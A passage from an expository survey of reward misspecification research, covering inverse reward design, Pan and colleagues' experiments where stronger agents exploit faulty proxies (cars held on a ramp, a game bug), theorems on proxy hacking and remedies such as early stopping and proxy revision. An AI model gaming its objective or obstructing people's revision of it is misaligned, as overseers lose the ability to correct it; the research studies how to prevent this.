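Shi and Knox prove that finding the lowest-cost set is equivalent to a standard problem about flow through a network of pipes, which computers can solve efficiently. Each outcome becomes a pipe whose capacity equals the outcome's cost. The solution is the set of pipes with the lowest total capacity that can be cut to stop all flow from the root causes to the outcomes that matter.

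The proof assumes that the graph is correct. Suppose passing close to someone also causes unease, and closeness has a measurement cost of 2. If the graph includes the arrow from closeness to unease, the lowest-cost set is jerk and closeness, with a total cost of 5. If the designer leaves out the arrow, the algorithm returns jerk alone, which is correct only for the incomplete graph. Replacing an outcome with its causes can also reintroduce the fault that Knox and colleagues found in reward functions for driving, which rewarded a way of driving instead of its results.

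In the fourth step, the software generates pairs of outcomes, and the person picks the one they prefer from each. Each question cuts the remaining region of weights near its centre. Earlier results on such methods show that the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of features times the logarithm of the required precision. Because every cut passes through the region, some weights remain whichever answer the person gives, so no answer can contradict the earlier ones. Shi and Knox present this as an advantage.

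With this procedure, however, one mistaken answer can permanently discard the right weights, and no later answer will reveal the mistake. For the same reason, the procedure cannot show that no weighting fits. That lack of fit was the sign of a missing feature in Bobu and colleagues' method and in the pairs that stay wrong under the trajectory alignment coefficient. The invented pairs also differ only in the listed outcomes, so a person who chooses between "12 metres, 1.0 metre of clearance" and "10 metres, 0.4 metres of clearance" never sees the arm swing past at eye level.

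Shi and Knox report no experiments, so nobody yet knows whether people can answer such questions reliably or whether designers who follow the procedure omit fewer features.

### Measuring whether the learning worked

Researchers usually test these methods on simulated people whose true weights they know. One common measure, called alignment, is the cosine of the angle between the learned weights and the true ones, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Another is how much reward the learned behaviour earns under the true weights. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) show in *Do we use the Right Measure?* that both measures can mislead, with the example of a vehicle whose reward penalises path length and squared jerk.

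| Weights on length and jerk | Alignment | True reward, first task | True reward, second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights: 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | −5.84 | −3.39 |
| Estimate A: 0.4, 0.6 | 0.98 | −5.92 | −3.56 |
| Estimate B: 0.6, 0.4 | 0.98 | −6.36 | −3.39 |

The two estimates have the same alignment, but A is clearly better on the first task and B is perfect on the second. A researcher who tested only on the first task would pick the wrong estimate for the second. The tasks differ only in where the vehicle has to go.

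Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that unless alignment is exactly 1, the learned behaviour can lose an unlimited amount of reward, because a small error in a weight can multiply a very large difference in a feature. They also prove that a good result in one task does not guarantee a good result in another.

These are worst cases, so the researchers also simulated a vehicle near people, a car in traffic and an arm serving drinks. The correlation between alignment and reward averaged only 0.41 to 0.45. The correlation between rewards in different tasks averaged 0.44 for the vehicle, 0.48 for the car and 0.80 for the arm. For some robots, results on one task can be a fairly good guide to results on another, though even for the arm the correlation was sometimes negative. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) likewise warns that comparing the weights of two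 rewards is a poor way to judge how much the resulting behaviour differs.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora recommend testing the learned weights on several tasks, perhaps chosen to be as difficult as possible for those weights. This would catch many wrong weights but not a missing feature, because the simulated person's true reward is a weighted sum of the same features the robot has. A robot could score perfectly on every task and still carry hot coffee over someone's lap if none of its features covers that.

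## A navigation robot on terrain its reward never mentioned

Suppose an engineer wants a robot to travel to a target. She expects it to encounter only grass and dirt paths, so she trains a classifier to recognise them and writes a reward for reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass. The robot then encounters lava. The classifier gives the lava a meaningless label, and because the reward depends on that label, the robot may drive straight in.

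Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues tell this story in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). They propose that a robot should treat a written reward as evidence about the true objective, and interpret it in the setting the designer wrote it for. None of Alice's training maps contained lava, so a reward with a heavy lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour on them. The robot therefore can't tell from the missing penalty whether she minds lava.

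They compare this to how people interpret speech. A listener who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. An omission is informative only if the speaker had a reason to mention what was left out, and Alice had no reason to mention lava.

### From the written reward to the possible true ones

The calculation starts from an assumption about Alice. She is more likely to write a reward if the behaviour it produces in training scores well under her true objective:

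probability of writing w̃ when the true weights are w ∝ exp(β × w·φ̃)

Here w̃ is the weights she wrote, φ̃ is the list of feature totals for the resulting behaviour on the training map, and w·φ̃ is that behaviour's score under the true weights. β describes her skill, as it described how reliably people chose good movements for the robot arm.

Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible set of true weights:

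probability that the true weights are w ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ̃)/Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of w before anyone sees Alice's reward. Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every reward she could have written.

For example, suppose the robot loses 1 point for every square it crosses. On the training map, it can cross seven squares of dirt or take a five-square shortcut that includes three squares of grass. Under Alice's reward, it takes the dirt route. Her true weight on each grass square is either 0 or −2, with both equally likely at first.

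The dirt route scores −7 under either grass weight, so the exponential is the same for both. The difference comes from Z, which also depends on the shortcut's score. Suppose β = 1 and Alice can choose between two rewards, one that leads to the dirt route and one that leads to the shortcut. If she doesn't mind grass, the shortcut scores −5 and she would write the dirt reward only 12% of the time. If grass has a weight of −2, the shortcut scores −11 and she would write the dirt reward 98% of the time. Her choice of the dirt reward therefore raises the probability that she dislikes grass from 50% to 89%.

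No route on the training map touches lava, so the lava weight doesn't affect any score, and the same calculation leaves the probabilities for that weight unchanged.

Z is hard to compute because it requires solving a separate planning problem for each reward Alice might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried estimating it from a sample of rewards. They also tried a shortcut, which treats the behaviour in training as β expert demonstrations and applies inverse reinforcement learning to them.

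### Across the lava or around it

Suppose the robot reaches a map with lava. The lava weight has a 90% chance of being 0 and a 10% chance of being −10. The robot can cross six squares, two of them lava, or go around on ten squares of dirt.

| Route | Score if lava is 0 | Score if lava is −10 | Average score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across | −6 | −26 | −8 | −26 |
| Around | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

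A robot that takes the written reward literally, with no lava penalty, crosses the lava. A robot that compares routes by their average scores also crosses it. Because the score is a weighted sum, averaging it over uncertain weights is the same as planning with the average weight, here −1, so the uncertainty has no further effect. A robot that compares routes by their worst scores goes around the lava.

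Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew a sample of possible weights and looked for the trajectory with the best score under the least favourable weights. In preliminary tests, choosing the least favourable weights separately at each step worked much better than choosing one set for the whole trajectory. They suggest this is because a small sample may not contain a single set of weights that scores every terrain pessimistically.

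Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Suppose the robot scores each route by how much better it is than going across. Going across then scores 0 under both weights, while going around scores −4 if lava is harmless and +16 if it is harmful. Going across has the better worst score, 0 against −4, so the robot now crosses the lava, although the map and the weights are unchanged. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by comparing against the average features of the robot's behaviour in training, which makes familiar behaviour the default.

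### Lavaland

The researchers tested the method on simulated grids called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They measured how often the robot entered a lava square.

In the simplest version, the robot had a lava detector that had never been triggered in training. In another version, which tested reward hacking, the robot had two terrain sensors whose readings always matched in training, but on the test maps one registered lava as the target. A robot that took the reward literally could head for the lava, while the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors detected.

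Two harder versions had no lava detector. The robot received 50 numbers for each square, and their average and spread depended on the terrain. The written reward was 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, the researchers fitted that reward directly to the numbers, using 1,000 samples of the three known terrains. In the other, a classifier first labelled each square as one of those terrains.

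The cautious robot avoided lava better than the literal one. When the reward used the raw numbers, the results were much the same as with a lava detector, because lava produced unfamiliar numbers whose value the training maps had not determined. Every method did much worse with the classifier. It had to give lava one of three familiar labels, and on many maps it probably labelled at least one lava square as the target.

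No person designed a reward in these tests. The researchers picked the written reward at random in the simpler versions and fixed it themselves in the harder ones. The results show that the inference and the planning can work together, but not that real designers make mistakes the way the formula assumes. The Hungry Thirsty study gives that assumption some support, since many of the rewards its practitioners wrote worked in easy layouts and failed in harder ones.

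### One reward for each room

Designers usually test a reward in several environments, and a change that fixes one often breaks another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let people write a separate reward for each environment and then merged the results. To merge them, software uses the same model of the designer to calculate how probable each written reward would be under a given set of true weights, then multiplies these probabilities together. If one room has a vase but no people and another has a person but no vase, the rewards written for them together narrow down the weights on both vases and people.

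In one study, 30 people used sliders to set reward weights for five grid maps. In another, 60 people did the same for a simulated seven-jointed arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Everyone tried both writing one reward for all the environments and writing a separate reward for each. Writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average, and people rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. It also reduced regret on new environments by 69.8%, where regret is how far the robot's behaviour falls short of the best possible score under the true reward.

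Some of this advantage might have come from the inference rather than from designing the rewards separately. To check, Ratner and colleagues applied the same inference to the single rewards. This reduced the single rewards' regret in the grid study, but separate rewards were still significantly better.

Further experiments on grids showed smaller average reductions, of 25.7% in time and 43.6% in regret. Separate rewards helped most when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types. When every map contained all five, people had to set every weight each time, and when each contained only two, both methods were easy. The time saving was significant with five maps, but not with three, seven or nine.

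The participants could all see the path the robot was supposed to take, so they only had to find weights that produced it. In practice, a designer would first have to decide what a good path looks like. Ratner and colleagues also planned with the average weights, which does not protect a robot from terrain that none of the maps contained.

### Choosing the next map

Alice's reward failed because nobody had tried it on a map with lava. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes software that chooses which environment the designer should look at next. It picks the one where the designer's response should most reduce uncertainty about the true weights. Another map of grass and dirt would provide no information about the lava weight, but on a map with lava the designer would see the robot cross the lava and add a penalty.

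The researchers tested this on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane of a three-lane highway with two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward had six features. The other cars and the cones could be arranged in about 274,000 ways. In each round, the software took about four minutes to compare 64 arrangements using 500 possible rewards. For comparison, the researchers also chose arrangements at random or by how close the other cars and cones were to the simulated car, with the closest preferred.

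With simulated designers, the software's choices led to less regret than either alternative. One of its choices was a road with only two other cars, where the vehicle crashed. A tester looking for crowded scenes would probably have skipped that road.

Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' institution then designed rewards over four rounds. He and Dragan counted seven kinds of fault, including collisions, speeding and leaving the road, and the software's choices led to the fewest faults. In some of the arrangements that experts rated most revealing, the car committed none of the seven faults but nearly crashed, so a search for those faults would have missed these cases.

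The designer can also add a feature after noticing in some environment that one is missing. The software then reinterprets all the earlier rewards using the longer list. This is an advantage over methods that only adjust weights. However, He and Dragan warn that the environments available during development need to cover those the robot will meet later. If the simulator does not include lava, for example, the software will never propose a map with lava.

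*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) asks the designer to choose between possible rewards for a training environment. This did substantially better in test environments than inferring the objective from a single written reward. But it has the same limit, because two rewards that differ only in lava weight produce the same behaviour on a map without lava, so the designer has no basis for choosing between them. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) keeps asking the designer questions as the robot encounters new batches of environments, and has the robot plan cautiously in the meantime.

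### Absent from training or overlooked

If the designer had written the reward for empty rooms, inverse reward design could keep the robot off path C, which passes too close to a person in the living room. Because the feature for passing within half a metre of someone would have been zero throughout training, its weight would still be uncertain, and a cautious robot would choose another path.

This works only if the robot can detect people and its list of features includes closeness to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a similar example of a robot that describes terrain only by its red, green and blue values. Probably no weighted sum of these values would come close to the true reward, so the method could not be expected to work well. *GIFT* (2026) describes a related problem in which rewards learned from demonstrations may be unpredictable for objects the demonstrations did not include.

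The method can do harm if there was a person in the training room and the designer didn't notice the problem, because it treats the oversight as evidence that the designer doesn't mind the robot passing close to people. With roughness weighted at 1, path C costs 11 and path B costs 14. Suppose the designer would want a penalty of 5 for passing close to someone, which raises the true cost of C to 16. If β is 1 and the designer chooses between a reward that leads to B and one that leads to C, the formula gives a 12% chance that the designer writes the one that leads to C. If closeness doesn't matter to the designer, the chance is 95%. A robot that started with even odds on whether the designer minds would lower the probability to 11% after seeing a reward that leads to C.

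If we assume a less skilled designer, this error is smaller. With β = 0.1, the probability falls only from 50% to 44%. However, the correct inference about grass is also weaker, with the probability rising from 50% to 57% instead of 89%.

Merging rewards from several rooms makes the error worse if the designer overlooks the same thing in each. With five such rooms, the calculated probability that the designer minds would fall to about 1 in 33,000, because the calculation treats the five rewards as independent evidence. But rewards often share the same oversight. For example, none of the ten driving rewards that Knox and colleagues examined closely included fuel. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of the designer is simple, and propose studying systematic errors and testing the model on people.

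### What caution costs

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would steer around a giant pot of gold just as it steers around lava. If the reference point is the starting position, a very uncertain robot also tends to stay where it is, which is safe in a garden but may be dangerous on a highway.

The designer can choose a milder form of caution. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that has learned a reward from demonstrations and can take a shortcut across one square of unknown value. When the agent plans with its average estimates, the shortcut is worth 8.0 and the detour 5.2, so it takes the shortcut. When it plans with the average minus two standard deviations, the shortcut's value drops to 2.7 and the agent takes the detour. The number of standard deviations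 sets how much expected value the agent will give up for safety.

Zhu (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, takes the opposite approach. When an agent reaches a state it had no concept of, it assigns that state the average value of the states it already knows, then learns from experience. Zhu proves that such an agent eventually learns about as efficiently as one that never encounters unknown states. This approach suits an agent that can survive its first visit to an unknown place, but a robot that drove onto lava would be destroyed before it could learn to avoid it.

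Another option is to be cautious about behaviour instead of individual features. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start with a reference policy, a known way of behaving. They assume that the written reward and the true one have a correlation of r over the situations this policy visits. The agent then prepares for the worst true reward that fits this assumption. Anything the reference policy never does could be arbitrarily bad. For other behaviour, the improvement in true reward over the reference policy is at least

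r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(D − g²)

where g is the improvement in the written reward and D measures how far the new behaviour departs from the reference policy. Both rewards are in standard deviations. If g is 1 and D is 2, the guaranteed improvement is 0.46 when r is 0.9, but slightly below zero when r is 0.7. With a less reliable reward, the agent therefore has to stay closer to what the reference policy does. Liu and colleagues say that there is no principled way to choose r.

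The researchers also tried to make the agent less cautious by limiting the possible true rewards to weighted sums of known features. This version did best when the list of features was right. When tested with features missing from the list, it did worse, while the version without a list hardly changed. The list makes the agent less cautious partly because it rules out the kind of omission the agent was supposed to guard against.

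Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer further questions would be the key to using the uncertainty well. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives a reason to keep asking by proving that, under certain conditions, a designer would need to supply an impractical amount of information to make a reward safe in advance for a very capable agent. The proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of dissimilar ones. A weighted sum of a few features requires far less information, because a lava penalty learned on one map applies to every other map. But this helps only if those few features capture what people care about.

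Some recent methods replace questions to the designer with help from a mentor. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proves that an agent with a mentor can achieve high reward even where some mistakes are permanent. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), the agent normally follows its own plan but hands control to a trusted mentor policy when it expects a bad enough result. It also follows a mentor at random times, less often as time goes on, to learn strategies it would not have tried. A mentor who recognises lava could guide Alice's robot around it without making the robot avoid every new kind of ground. But if the classifier confidently labels the lava as dirt, the robot may not ask for help.

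## Traffic, insulin and epidemic simulators: what stronger optimisation does to a missing value

A robot that meets lava for the first time fails because its surroundings have changed, but a faulty reward can also cause failures in familiar surroundings once the agent gets better at maximising it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* by training agents of increasing ability on deliberately faulty rewards. For each task they defined a true reward, hid it from the agent and used it only to judge the results.

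### Nine faulty rewards

The experiments used four simulators. In the first, a few self-driving cars travel among simulated human drivers, either past an on-ramp or through a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to one. In the second, which uses data from Austin, Texas, the agent sees COVID-19 test results each day and can raise, lower or maintain restrictions on a five-level scale. In the third, the agent chooses a dose of insulin every five minutes for a patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth is the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies along a river and shoots enemies.

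The proxies have three kinds of fault. A wrong weight counts one of the right features too little. A wrong measure replaces a quantity with another that seems to capture the same idea, such as average speed instead of commute time. A wrong scope covers the right quantity in only part of the world. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion into local streets.

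| Simulator | True reward | Fault in the proxy | Kind of fault | Did true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes, little acceleration | Acceleration counts too little | Weight | No |
| Traffic | Same | Lane changes count too little | Weight | Suddenly |
| Traffic | Same | Average speed replaces commute time | Measure | Suddenly |
| Traffic | Same | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Suddenly |
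| Epidemic | Health, economy, political cost | Health counts too little | Weight | No |
| Epidemic | Same | No political cost | Measure | Suddenly |
| Riverraid | Survival, smooth movement | Smoothness counts too little | Weight | No |
| Riverraid | Game score | Rewards survival, penalises shooting | Measure | No |
| Insulin | Low cost of treatment | Health risk replaces cost | Measure | Gradually |

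True reward fell in five of the nine cases. Only one of the four wrong weights lowered it, compared with three of the four wrong measures, though the difference may depend on how large the researchers made each fault. They class the missing political cost as a wrong measure, but it is also an omitted attribute, something people care about that no feature measures.

### The car that stopped merging

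In the merging task, the agent controls cars that have to join a highway from a ramp. The true reward favours short commutes, and the proxy favours a high average speed. Agents with small networks had the cars merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks kept the cars stopped on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because the cars on the highway no longer had to slow down and they greatly outnumbered the cars on the ramp.

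Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp, and each has a kilometre to go. If the ramp car merges, all 20 travel at 20 metres per second, so the average commute is 50 seconds. If it stops, the other 19 travel at 25 metres per second and arrive in 40 seconds. The average speed of all 20 cars rises from 20 to 23.75 metres per second. But if the ramp car is still waiting after ten minutes, the average commute is at least 68 seconds.

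A stationary car can lower the average speed by at most its own share, here a twentieth, but it can lengthen the average commute without limit. Stopping one car therefore raises the average speed once the other cars go 5.3% faster. A designer who had watched only the small networks would have had no reason to notice this difference, because their cars merged.

Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change in behaviour a phase transition. They conclude that trends in weaker agents are not enough to predict what stronger ones will do.

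### Other ways to make an agent stronger

The researchers varied network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulator. As a check, they also tried three other ways of strengthening an agent.

In Riverraid, the true reward rose at first and then fell as the agent trained for longer on the proxy that undervalues smoothness, although larger networks had done no harm with the same proxy. The true reward also fell, while the proxy stayed about the same, when the agent in the traffic simulator could control its acceleration more finely and when testing more of the population in the epidemic simulator gave the agent better information.

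They also measured the correlation between the proxy and true rewards over 30 trajectories. It was clearly positive for most tasks, even when the agent had learned to exploit the proxy, and negative only for the merging task with average speed as the proxy. A good correlation on an agent's current behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the proxy will remain safe as the agent improves.

In Riverraid, one proxy worked well by accident. The researchers rewarded the plane for surviving without shooting, while the true reward was the game's score. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored points by passing checkpoints. Some agents, however, found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without flying.

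Pan and colleagues then tested whether software detectors could spot harmful agents without seeing the true reward. The detectors compared each agent's choices with those of a small agent that people had checked. Random guessing would rank a harmful agent as more suspicious than a harmless one 50% of the time. One detector did so 88% of the time in the epidemic task but only 57% in the merging task with the wrong scope. Another scored 81% in the merging task with a wrong weight but 45% in the epidemic task. Each task had only 10 to 23 agents, so these figures are rough.

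### Which reward is the true one?

Some of these results look less like failures from another point of view. In the epidemic simulator, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier. This kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low, but people lived under strict rules when there was little sign of a crisis in hospitals. The true reward penalised this on political grounds, though a health official might reasonably call the same policy a success.

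In the insulin task, larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues took the view of a patient who cannot easily afford treatment, and priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. At those prices, one avoided visit pays for about 4,200 units, but the larger networks' treatment still cost more overall. The researchers counted the higher cost as a loss of true reward, although the patient was healthier.

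Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, swapped the proxy and true objectives in the insulin simulator. Their proxy gives priority to saving money on insulin, and their true reward is the patient's health. An agent trained on this proxy alone let blood sugar move far outside the healthy range. In 2026, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues still used the traffic, epidemic and insulin simulators to test ways of specifying rewards, with two different true rewards per simulator. In all this work, the true reward is a formula that researchers chose, so the experiments can show that optimising one objective harms another, but not which objective people should have.

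### When a missing attribute must cause harm

Pan and colleagues found harm in some cases but not others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out when harm is certain. In their model, if the optimisation settles on a final state, the attributes that the proxy leaves out end up at their lowest possible values. That may be tolerable if those values are not very low, so a second theorem deals with how bad the result can be.

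The theorem assumes that the true value rises with every attribute, that the proxy rises with every attribute it includes, and that raising any attribute uses up resources. Its main condition is that, for every amount u, the possible states worth at least u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or worth less than u.

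Under this condition, for any value u, however low, and any unnamed attribute, there is a level B such that, if the attribute can fall below B, fully optimising the proxy eventually brings the true value down to u or lower. This holds for every choice of named attributes and every optimisation algorithm. The condition is also necessary, because without it the result would fail for some incomplete proxy.

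Diminishing returns are enough to meet the condition if each attribute contributes separately to total value and to resource use, and if increasing any attribute always takes more than a negligible amount of resources. The extra value from one more unit of resources must shrink towards zero as an attribute grows.

Suppose 12 units of effort can be divided among three attributes, and the true value is the sum of the natural logarithms of the three amounts. The proxy includes only the first two. At the start, each attribute has 2 units, and 6 units are unused.

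| Effort on each attribute | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 1.39 | 2.08 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 3.22 | 3.91 |
| 5.5, 5.5, 1 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| 5.9, 5.9, 0.2 | 3.55 | 1.94 |
| 5.995, 5.995, 0.01 | 3.58 | −1.02 |

At first the agent uses the idle effort, and both scores rise. After that, it can improve the first two attributes only by taking effort from the third. Between the second row and the last, the proxy rises by 0.36 while the true value falls by 4.93, so someone who saw only the proxy would see slow, steady improvement.

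The example also shows why the theorem needs its conditions. Optimisation leaves the person worse off than at the start only if the third attribute can fall below about 0.23. If a law kept it at 1 or above, the agent would stop at the third row, which is still better than the first. If the true value were the sum of the three attributes, without logarithms, the agent would finish with 6, 6 and 0, worth 12, which is double the starting value. No other use of the effort would do better, so leaving out the third attribute would have done no harm.

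### How rarely a proxy is safe

A designer might still hope for a simplified reward that could never mislead an agent. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Otherwise the rewards are unhackable, and an agent that improves its score on one can never lower its score on the other.

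Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom but nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. One that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

The first proxy is safe only because the robot either always cleans a room or never does. Suppose it can also decide at random. A robot that cleans the attic one day in ten, and does nothing else, averages 0.1 under both rewards. A robot that cleans only the kitchen every day scores 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. The proxy now ranks the first robot higher, even though it cleans less.

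Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can use any policy, including ones that choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same score. No useful simplification is therefore possible. The result holds for any environment with finitely many states and actions, even if the agent considers only policies that are close to the best under the proxy, or only policies that rarely act at random.

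The proof relies on the fact that a policy's expected return is a sum, over all states and actions, of the reward for each action in each state multiplied by how often the policy takes that action there. Each reward function can therefore be treated as a direction in a space whose coordinates are these frequencies. Unless two reward functions point in the same direction, some small change in the frequencies raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. An agent that can adjust its action probabilities freely can make that change.

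This is a demanding standard, as the researchers acknowledge. It counts even policies that an agent is unlikely to find, such as those that do badly on the proxy but very well on the true reward. For example, they note that a robot learning to wash dishes will probably not solve climate change by accident. A hackable proxy may never cause problems in practice, but its designer cannot rely on the formula alone to prevent them.

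### Restricting what the agent can do

With a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy nearly always exists. This requires that the policies' action frequencies not all lie on one line, a condition that *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* omits and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) supplies. They do lie on one line if, for example, there are three policies and the third tosses a coin at the start to decide which of the other two to follow. The third always scores halfway between the other two, so any two rewards that distinguish the policies rank all three in either the same order or the opposite one.

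A finite list helps a designer who can check each option, such as a hospital choosing among ten approved dosing plans. It is less useful for a neural network whose probabilities can vary continuously. The 2026 analysis also shows that an inaccurate simulator can cause a similar problem even when the reward is right, by making the worse of two policies look better. For simulators, even a finite list does not guarantee that a useful safe approximation exists.

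Another option is to keep the agent close to a reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues use a looser definition of reward hacking, in which a trained agent does worse than the reference policy under the true reward. They argue that designers choose proxies that work for ordinary behaviour. Higher speeds go with shorter commutes when people drive normally, but not when a car waits on a ramp forever, which human drivers hardly ever do.

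They trained agents on the proxy minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy. The table shows the agents' true reward (higher is better) in three simulators. The traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Behaviour | Traffic | Epidemic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Trained on the proxy with the best penalty | −1.15 | −10.24 | −47.6 |
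| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

All three agents in the second row did much worse than the reference policy, which confirms that these proxies are harmful. With the penalty, the agents gained about 84% of the possible improvement over the reference in the traffic task and 86% in the insulin task, but only 21% in the epidemic task.

Penalising unusual actions did not improve on the reference policy in the insulin or epidemic tasks. Giving slightly less insulin than usual at every step looks like a small departure, but it can leave the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. The more successful penalties instead compared how often the agent's policy and the reference policy reached each situation.

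The third row somewhat overstates the penalty's performance, because it reports the best of several kinds and strengths of penalty, and choosing the best one required knowing the true reward. In theory, a designer could set the strength from the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, but would have to estimate that correlation too. Liu and colleagues report better worst-case results than this penalty's, using a method designed for the worst plausible true reward. Both approaches work best when the reference policy is already decent and the true reward doesn't require very different behaviour.

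### Stopping early

In the example with 12 units of effort, the agent would have done well to stop at 5, 5 and 2. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied how often such a turning point occurs and whether an agent can find it without seeing the true reward. They generated small artificial worlds with random pairs of true and proxy rewards, then gradually increased how strongly the agent optimised the proxy. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. Random rewards may not resemble the ones designers write, so the rate could be different in practice.

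Their explanation also treats rewards as directions. The available policies fill a region with flat sides and sharp corners. At first, the agent can move straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the angle between the two rewards is less than 90°. When the agent reaches a side, it has to move along that side, and the new direction may lower the true reward. In the example, the agent reaches such a side when it runs out of idle effort.

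This suggests a stopping rule. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ. Any step within 90° − θ of the proxy's direction is then within 90° of the true reward's direction, so it cannot lower the true reward. The agent stops before its first step outside that limit. If θ is 30°, the limit is 60°, so each step must gain at least half as much proxy reward as an equally long step in the proxy's direction.

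The rule has to be safe for every possible true reward within the angle θ, so it can stop the agent while the actual true reward is still rising. If the designer sets θ too low, the guarantee no longer holds. Karwowski and colleagues prove their result for worlds with finitely many states and an agent that always climbs in the steepest direction. Neural networks learn less regularly, and Pan and colleagues' agents sometimes changed their behaviour abruptly. The guarantee therefore does not cover large networks, though stopping their training early is still a sensible precaution.

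### Penalties for side effects

Another remedy is to make the agent leave every unnamed attribute at its starting value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in true value, provided the proxy measures the named attributes correctly when the others are held at those values. In the example, the agent finishes at 5, 5 and 2, which is worth 3.91. This is a large improvement on the start, though an equal split of 4, 4 and 4 would be worth 4.16.

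In practice, designers usually add a penalty for change instead of an absolute rule, and a modest error in the penalty's weight can then remove all protection. Suppose the agent loses λ for every unit by which the third attribute changes. Taking effort from that attribute raises the proxy by 0.2 per unit at first, and by just under 0.17 per unit by the end. The agent therefore leaves the attribute alone if λ is 0.21, but takes all the effort from it if λ is 0.16.

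It is harder to penalise changes to things nobody thought to list. In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed comparing the world with how it would probably have been if the agent had never existed, and penalising any large difference. This can cover forgotten attributes, but it also penalises beneficial changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect such penalties to remain difficult to build reliably. The penalties are better suited to tasks that should leave most of the world unchanged, such as moving a box across a room, than to tasks like managing an epidemic, where a useful policy has to change a great deal.

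### People who revise the reward

A person can also watch the agent and change the proxy as the situation changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first consider an agent that might destroy a large amount of an unnamed attribute for a tiny gain in a named one. The only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. They get a more useful result for an agent that lowers an unnamed attribute only when this frees resources for the named ones.

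With such an agent, the person should name the attributes that would add the most value per extra unit of resources. When the three attributes are at 5, 5 and 2, that is the third. If the person names it, the agent moves effort to it from the other two, and the true value rises until all three are at 4. Unless someone revises the proxy at that point, the agent keeps moving effort and drains the first two. The person must therefore review the proxy often enough to keep up with the agent's changes to the world, and the agent must not obstruct the revision.

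Revision works even better if the agent can also keep unnamed attributes unchanged. In each round, the person names the attributes that are most and least valuable at the margin, and the agent gives up some of the least valuable to get more of the most valuable. If the attributes start at 5, 5 and 2, the first round brings them to 3.5, 5 and 3.5, worth 4.11, and the second to 3.5, 4.25 and 4.25, worth 4.15. Further rounds approach the best possible value of 4.16. The proxy never includes more than two attributes at once, but the person has to know about all three and how they compare.

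Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) automated reward revision in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. An agent trains on the written reward, and a person compares its trajectories with those of a reference policy. A neural network then learns a correction to add to the reward, and the agent trains again.

The method does not change the written reward where it matches the person's preferences. Where the two differ, it mainly lowers the reward for the trajectory the person rejected instead of raising the reward for the other one. When the researchers used the ordinary loss for learning from comparisons, the corrected reward also overrated poor actions by the reference policy, and results were worse and less stable.

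They tested the method on the traffic, epidemic and insulin simulators and on a small gardening task. It matched or beat every alternative within the number of comparisons they allowed, and the final agents did better than the reference policies. They ran each method only three times per task, and in the traffic simulator the new method's advantage over some alternatives was not statistically significant.

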